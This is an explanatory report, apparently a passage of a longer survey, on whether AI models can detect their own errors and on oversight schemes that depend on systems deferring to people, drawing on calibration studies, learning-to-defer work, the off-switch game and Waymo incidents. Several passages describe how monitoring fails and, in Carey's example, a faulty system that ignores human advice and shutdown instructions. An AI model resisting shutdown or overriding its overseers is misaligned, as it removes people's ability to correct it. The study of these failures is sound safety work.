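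Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how such reports arise in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Some of its features produce "no" as the default answer. Other features, in earlier layers, respond to the injected change and suppress the "no" features, which lets the model answer "yes". Before post-training, the model reported injections about equally often whether or not there was one. The developers of another model, OLMo, published a copy after each stage of training. In those copies, the ability to tell the difference first appeared at the stage where the model learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

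Post-training also seems to make models deny changes they register. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's hidden states associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from zero to 7%. A model's report that nothing is unusual may therefore reflect a habit learned in post-training.

It is also unclear what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to keep mentioning it. Gemma 3 reported an injected thought in 49% of these trials, compared with 11% of the trials with an injection and none of the trials with neither. It may have reported an injected thought because the only other answer was that nothing had happened. But when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they still did not reliably distinguish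 the prompt trials from the injection trials, and Llama 3.1 70B performed close to chance.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular, but do not rule out introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an anomaly is a form of introspective access, as long as the report depends on the internal change and does not simply put it into words. This part of the dispute is about how to define introspection, since both sides can accept that a model sometimes detects that its state is unusual.

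### An odd state and a wrong answer

None of these injection experiments tested whether a model can tell that an answer is wrong. Unlike an injected concept, a wrong answer may fit the conversation perfectly. A model that learned a false date in training may recall it as smoothly as a true one. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that when a model errs because it retrieves false knowledge, its internal states are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. An unusual question may also put a model in an unusual state, and the model may still answer correctly.

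Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection because it concerns the model's own output. He gave Claude a sentence, put an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its hidden states before the reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Apparently the model compares what it said with what it was about to say. Such a check could catch a slip, but not an error the model was already going to make.

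A model can also recognise some gaps in its knowledge without introspection. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which a model appeared to use separate mechanisms to distinguish known names from unknown ones and to retrieve facts about them. Recognising that a name is unfamiliar can help a model abstain on a question about a person it has never encountered. It would help less with an obscure fact about a famous person, because the name is familiar even if the fact is missing.

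Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's use of a signal about its own processing to hedge or control its answers would be better evidence of self-monitoring. Researchers could test whether a model monitors its own correctness by injecting some changes that make it answer wrongly and others, equally large, that leave its answers right. If the model had inside information about its errors, it would abstain more often after the changes that cause them than after the others.

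## How well current systems predict their own success

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Models now also work as agents that edit files, run commands and react to the results, often over dozens of steps. To forecast success at such a task, a model has to predict how the whole sequence will go, including any mistakes it will make.

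### Forecasts before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, they asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had it attempt them. The models had to forecast without hidden reasoning, since they could otherwise have solved the task before answering. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

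In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one after another. It earned $1 for each task it accepted and solved, and lost $1 for each it accepted and failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. On average, a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing, while one that accepted only the tasks it would solve would earn 50 cents per offer. The model could see how its earlier tasks had turned out.

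Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose because it turned down the offers it considered riskier. It had not become better at telling the two kinds of task apart. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. After repeated failures, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, its expected gain from an offer is 60 cents, so accepting is rational. If its real chance is 50%, it gains nothing on average, but the error is in the estimate rather than the decision.

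In the third experiment, ten models repaired faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Then their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail too, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

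### Judging finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repair tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the model doing the repair estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after reading the finished repair.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
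|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted after reading the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the repair | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better before attempting the tasks than afterward, even though they had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, these differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that when a repair looks plausible, the reviewing model becomes more confident and gives less weight to the task's difficulty.

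Confidence usually fell as the work progressed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But the estimate fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on those that failed, so the decline did not predict failure. The Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident as they progressed, perhaps because they were judging their own work as they did it.

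Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line repair would work, but it failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

The bug-hunting instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones. This improved calibration but did not help identify the failures. A simple formula fitted to known results improved calibration more, reducing the *expected calibration error* (the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of forecasts with similar confidence) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. For Gemini and Claude, bug-hunting lowered confidence more on failures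 (by 18 and 16 points) than on successes (by 5 and 8). That would make failures easier to tell from successes, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

### What improves with capability

In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, with two models of 9 billion parameters. The tasks required typing commands into a computer terminal, for example to configure a system or process data. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. These are the results on a benchmark of 100 tasks called TBLite, with average predictions worked out from the other two columns:

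| Model | Actual success | Overestimate | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |

The strongest model has the smallest gap between predicted and actual success, but mainly because it succeeds more often. Success rates differ by 31 points, while average predictions differ by 9. A model that predicted 85% for every task would become well calibrated once it succeeded 85% of the time, even if it had learned nothing about its limits. GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), and it would have scored 0.20 or lower by predicting 73% for every task. On a harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, all three models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

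GLM-5.2 was clearly better than the two small models at recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the same 32 attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and had it pick the most promising one. Random choices would have been right 42% of the time, and perfect choices 85%. The small models reached 54% and 55%, and GLM-5.2 reached 65%.

Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models did not consistently forecast their own success better. Within the Claude family, stronger models were less overconfident on the Python tasks and tended to be better at telling which tasks they would solve, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On the repair tasks, models that solved more were typically no better at telling which ones they would solve. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier, likewise concludes that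 better reasoning does not necessarily improve a model's knowledge of itself.

Calibration can also improve when discrimination does not. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.048 for the earlier Sonnet 4, but it was no better at separating the requests it would refuse from the rest. Llama 3.1 405B separated them about as well as the Claude models but predicted refusal far too often, so only 80% of its predictions were right, compared with 96% for Sonnet 4.5. A developer can correct that bias using past results, but weak discrimination is harder to fix because the forecasts lack the information needed to correct them.

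### Training a model to judge itself

Training can supply some of that information, but it can also change what the model can solve, because the same network judges and solves. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (June 2026), researchers trained six models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. They labelled each problem by letting the model try it five times before this training. If the model's ability then falls, it will accept problems it can no longer solve, even if it has learned the labels perfectly. The researchers therefore retested every model's ability after training.

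In the simplest form of supervised training, models learned to output the correct label, "solve" or "delegate". They kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. As training went on, one model matched the old labels more closely while its ability declined. Models taught to write a reason before the label kept between 83% and 90% of their original performance on average.

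With reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasons and was rewarded when its decision matched the label and penalized for drifting too far from the original model. It kept about 100% of its performance in both subjects. The drift penalty explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. In mathematics, supervised training with a similar penalty kept at least 90% of performance in the two smallest Qwen3 models but produced worse decisions. A separate classifier left the solver unchanged, so the abilities it judged did not shift during training, but it was less accurate than the model trained by reinforcement.

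The judgements were useful in practice. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69% of mathematics problems right alone, 72% when randomly chosen problems were passed to a much larger model, and 80% when it chose the same number to pass on itself. On programming problems, which were not in the training, its decisions matched its own successes more closely than those of another small model, so they reflected more than general difficulty. This does not establish privileged access, because an outside model trained on the same record of successes might have learned as much. The largest model trained to judge itself had only 14 billion parameters.

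In a long task, a useful forecast should also change as the work proceeds. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. The reward was based on the Brier score, which compared the forecasts with the final outcome. In a simulated household, the model's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the AUROC of its early forecasts rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but struggled to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

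Hathidara also shows that a test can easily overstate a model's ability to predict its own success, because the model's confidence may only track how long an attempt has lasted. In recorded attempts from three environments, the trained model's confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85. A formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output did better in two of the three.

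### Learning from unreliable feedback

Deployed models rarely receive verified feedback on their answers, and users may accept a wrong answer or dispute a right one. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested in *LADDER* whether models could learn their strengths from users' reactions. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered exam questions in 20 subjects. A simulated user with expertise in three of the subjects commented on each answer. Each model estimated its accuracy in every subject, once without history and once after reading a session of 50 questions with the user's comments.

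Fifteen of the 18 models gave less accurate estimates after reading the comments. GPT-5.5's average error rose only from 14 to 16 percentage points, but GLM-5's rose from 10 to 43. The task is hard partly because a session contains only two or three questions per subject. When GPT-5.5 instead received correct verdicts on about 400 answers, its average error was 1 point. Reversing 30% of those verdicts at random raised the error to 29 points.

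Several strong models also underestimated themselves when they gave estimates without any history. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 93% of the questions right but underestimated its accuracy by 68 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated its own by 23 points. Models overestimated themselves on programming tasks they often failed, while some underestimated themselves on exam questions they rarely missed. Both errors would occur if models adjusted their forecasts too little for difficulty. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did.

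### Abstention by the leading models of late 2026

None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026. The best evidence on those models comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current version of the factual recall test that Jackson and colleagues built in 2025. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By early November 2026, the scores had reached 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, although the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

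The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. This rate has fallen in some newer models and risen in others. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that on the earlier version of the test, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 but abstained less, so its hallucination rate rose from 64% to 73% and its net score stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the rate also rose for Opus 5, by 14 points to 50%, although its overall score improved.

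A low hallucination rate does not prove good discrimination between right and wrong answers, because a model can lower its rate by withholding both. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it answers fewer than half the questions correctly.

Which model does best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answers about 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. If the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a right answer (τ = 0.8 in the utility formula), Carbon's utility is about 0.08 and Fable 5.1's is about −0.04. Fable 5.1 would then do better by never answering, even though it gets more questions right than Carbon.

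## Oversight that relies on the system to defer

In many plans for supervising AI, the system acts alone unless it judges a task to be beyond its competence, and then defers to a person. Online platforms moderate content in a similar way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how an algorithm filters out material that is easy to recognise as inappropriate, while human moderators screen the rest.

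The attraction is that people have to look at only a small share of the decisions. The argument that this is safe has four premises:

1. When the system's decision would be wrong, the system nearly always judges itself out of its depth.
2. Whenever it judges this, it hands the decision over.
3. The person who receives the decision gets it right, and soon enough.
4. The system hands over few enough decisions for people to deal with them all.

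Ordinary code can satisfy the second premise by handing a case to a person whenever a confidence score falls below a threshold. Designers can measure how well people decide and how many cases they receive, because every handover leaves a record. The first premise is the weakest because it requires the system to assess itself correctly on the inputs where its ability fails, and whatever causes an error may also keep the system from detecting it. A missed error looks like any other confident decision, so nobody reviews it.

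Experiments give little support to this premise. Across the three coding models and all the assessment methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or more. A rule that handed over every task with an estimate below 70% would have missed most of the failures.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose a system faces 10,000 decisions and would get 1,000 of them wrong. It defers 1,500, including 800 of the wrong ones. Even if people decide all 1,500 correctly, 200 errors remain among the 8,500 decisions the system makes itself, a rate of 2.4%. To reach one error in a thousand while still deferring 1,500, the system could miss only about eight errors, so it would have to catch about 99.2% of them instead of 80%.

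The alternative is for the system to hand over more decisions. The number of extra decisions depends on how the system's confidence is distributed. The results below assume that its confidence follows one bell curve for right decisions and another of equal width for wrong ones.

| | Original system | Same discrimination, more handovers | Same handovers, better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed over | 1,500 | about 7,300 | 1,500 |
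| Errors caught, out of 1,000 | 800 | 997 | 992 |
| Error rate of the remaining decisions | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Even the original system's AUROC of 0.95 is far above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured when coding models judged repairs.

The figures also assume that the system keeps catching the same share of its errors. Suppose conditions change so that 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong, and the system catches only half of those while still deferring about 8% of the decisions it would get right. It then hands over about 2,050 decisions, roughly a third more than before, but 19% of the decisions it makes alone are wrong, eight times the earlier rate. A supervisor who watched only the number of handovers would badly underestimate the change.

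### Taking the person's errors into account

People also make mistakes. If they get 5% of the 1,500 deferred decisions wrong, that adds 75 errors, more than the eight that a nearly perfect detector would miss.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system is judged by the final decision, whoever makes it. Their example is a skin cancer model that correctly gives low confidence on melanomas without pigment, which it is bad at recognising. Ordinary abstention would send all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should also defer less often on that group. Madras and colleagues show that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person's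 expected loss is the same for every input.

Mozannar and Sontag show that when all errors are equally bad and consulting the person carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer. A system that is 70% sure should keep the case if the person would be right only 60% of the time, and one that is 90% sure should defer if the person would be right 97% of the time. If consulting the person does carry a penalty, the person's advantage must be at least as large as that penalty.

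A classifier can learn this rule by treating "defer" as one more label. Each training example contains an input, the right answer and the answer a person gave. Training raises the score of the right answer, and it also raises the score of "defer" if the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's score becomes proportional to the probability that it is right, and the score of "defer" becomes proportional to the probability that the person is right. Suppose the two possible answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the person is right 80% of the time on such inputs. Dividing 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 by their sum gives scores of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers because "defer" has the highest score.

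Training the classifier together with the deferral rule can also change what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that cannot fit two groups of cases at once, and an expert who is always right about the larger group. The two perform best together when the model concentrates on the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. A model trained this way would do badly if the expert were unavailable.

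The method needs records of people's decisions together with the right answers. Such records are scarcest for rare and new kinds of case. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many people, since different people tend to make similar errors. Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that works when some expert decisions are missing and controls how much work each expert receives.

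The weak premise remains, because the rule still compares the person's reliability with the system's estimate of its own. If the system assigns 95% confidence to a wrong answer and estimates that the person is right 90% of the time, it decides the case itself instead of deferring.

### Asking a mentor before an irreversible step

A system could instead learn from a person which actions are safe, and ask whenever it has not yet learned enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns while it acts, where a single mistake may be irreparable, and that can ask a mentor what to do at each step. The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

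In general, no agent can achieve this. The proof uses situations laid out along a line and divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks the mentor has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 60,000, but the agent takes nearly half a million of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 2%, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

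Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor follows a rule from a known class, and that an agent could learn this class if mistakes were harmless.

1. It gives a weight to each candidate rule and picks one, with probability in proportion to its weight, to propose an action.
2. It looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and records the answer.
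4. It also asks at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor.

Learning limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. This depends on *local generalization*, the assumption that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor.

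Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10. The agent would then ask on more than half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "barely sublinear" for large n, and expect that an initial set of data could improve it significantly.

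The agent has to judge the similarity between situations perfectly, though it does not have to judge its own competence. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask for help. The guarantee also depends on a mentor who answers before the agent acts and who is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

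### When the system is wrongly certain

Even a system that can ask for help needs a reason to accept the answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three options: act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with zero for switching off. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting is

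E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the robot's expectation. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −40 if it is bad. The table gives the value the robot expects from acting and from waiting.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
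|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.00 | 9.00 | 7.70 |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 8.99 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

A robot that is 90% confident should wait even for the fallible human, but at 99.9% it should wait only for the perfect one. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting and loses if the human might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics.

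In the original game, the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, but the calculation is the same if it is unsure of its facts or its skill. In either case, deferral depends on the system being appropriately uncertain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming error can remove the incentive to defer. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half the cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. A safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human advises, and it ignores an instruction to shut down.

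The human then loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would do better without the system. The faulty system is uncertain about which case applies but not about its reward function, where the error lies, so its uncertainty doesn't protect her. Designers can't solve this just by making a system more uncertain, because the uncertainty has to cover the particular mistake it makes.

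Carey compares this with a system hard-coded to obey a shutdown instruction regardless of its calculations. The human can then order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. He argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module instead of on the system's whole model of the world and human values. Safety in this example depends on the human noticing the disobedience in time, without requiring the system to recognise its own error.

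Researchers disagree about whether a system should override a mistaken human. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues considered this a feature and Carey considered it a bug. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this kind follows shutdown requests under four conditions, one of which is that it knows everything the human observes. That condition is hard to meet where oversight is most useful, since a person who corrects a system has often seen something that it has not.

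### Handovers in automated driving

United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires cars that keep their lane automatically on public roads to defer to the driver. The car must recognise when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 kilometres per hour, it travels about 360 metres in that time.

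In a simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. To allow for the slowest of them at 130 kilometres per hour, a car would have to foresee the edge of its competence more than 900 metres before reaching it.

Driverless taxis cannot hand control to a passenger. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, calls its system "Level 4", which means it must handle all driving within set areas or conditions and stop safely by itself if something fails. The cars can ask remote staff for advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff answer specific requests rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the car may reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

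On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in already congested streets.

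SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some cars were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

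This was mainly a failure of the fourth premise, that people can handle all the handovers. Staffing that suits normal days can fail when one cause affects every car. Suppose 70 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request. If 1,500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits nearly 11 minutes, and it may have to send another at the next intersection.

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the backlog but also removes a check, so safety depends on how well the cars assess such intersections on their own.

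Deferral can also fail because the person gives the wrong answer, even when the system recognises that it needs help. This happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had its signals on. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms, but the remote worker answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus was picking up children. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

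Outsiders cannot calculate how well such deferral works overall. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions to seven companies that operate automated vehicles, including how often remote staff intervene. None disclosed this, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That figure would cover only the cases that a car referred to remote staff, so estimating how many errors the cars miss would also require examining the cases they did not refer.

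### Alternatives to self-assessment

Designers can fix operating limits in advance, such as a maximum speed, a mapped area or a list of permitted drugs. Ordinary code can enforce these limits however confident the system is. But the system must then also decline cases beyond the limits that it would have handled well. The limits protect only against conditions that designers foresaw and instruments can detect. On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars were inside their permitted area when conditions changed. The company eventually imposed a new limit by pausing the service and directing the cars to pull over.

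Where a task has a reliable outside check, as mathematical proof does, the system can release only the answers that pass. This takes computing time, and the system withholds some right answers because it cannot prove them.

A separate assessor can judge the system's work instead. In principle, several independent assessors would meet the target of catching 99.2% of errors. If each of three caught 80%, together they would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Together they would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 700 of the 9,000 right decisions, people would have to handle about 2,900 cases instead of 1,500.

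However, assessors built from similar models are far from independent. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to forecast the outcome of repairs before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished repairs, the models agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of these agreements were correct. The bug search also reduced the share of failed repairs that an assessor rated at least 70% likely to work, from 72% to 45%, but it cost 52 cents per repair instead of 23.

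An assessor with different training is not necessarily better. In the mathematics experiments in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, small add-on assessors scored 0.62 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, while models trained with reinforcement learning to judge themselves scored 0.84 to 0.85.

Under deferral by default, a person decides every case except those of a kind on which the system has already proved reliable. New kinds of case then go to a person even if the system's confidence is high, provided that they are recognised as new. This takes more of people's time. At three minutes each, 10,000 decisions take 500 hours, compared with 75 hours for 1,500. People who approve thousands of correct decisions in a row may also stop checking them carefully. The extra work is easier to justify if the default applies only to irreversible actions, such as deleting records or giving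 a dangerous drug.

Random audits measure how many errors get through, but don't prevent them. An auditor picks decisions at random from those the system did not defer and checks whether they were right. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors among n decisions would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So if about 3,000 audited decisions contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If the auditor finds one error, the same conclusion requires a sample of about 4,700.

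At three minutes each, 3,000 audits take 150 hours, twice as long as handling the 1,500 deferred decisions. A system also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. With a true error rate of 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 audits without an error. High error rates take far fewer audits to detect. In the original example, where 2.4% of the undeferred decisions were wrong, an audit of only 100 has about a 91% chance of finding at least one error.

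An audit's result holds only for the conditions under which the auditors drew the sample, so they need to repeat the audit if the inputs change. The sample must be random, because auditors who check only low-confidence cases will miss the confident errors that the audit is meant to find. Auditors also need a way to establish the right answer for each case.
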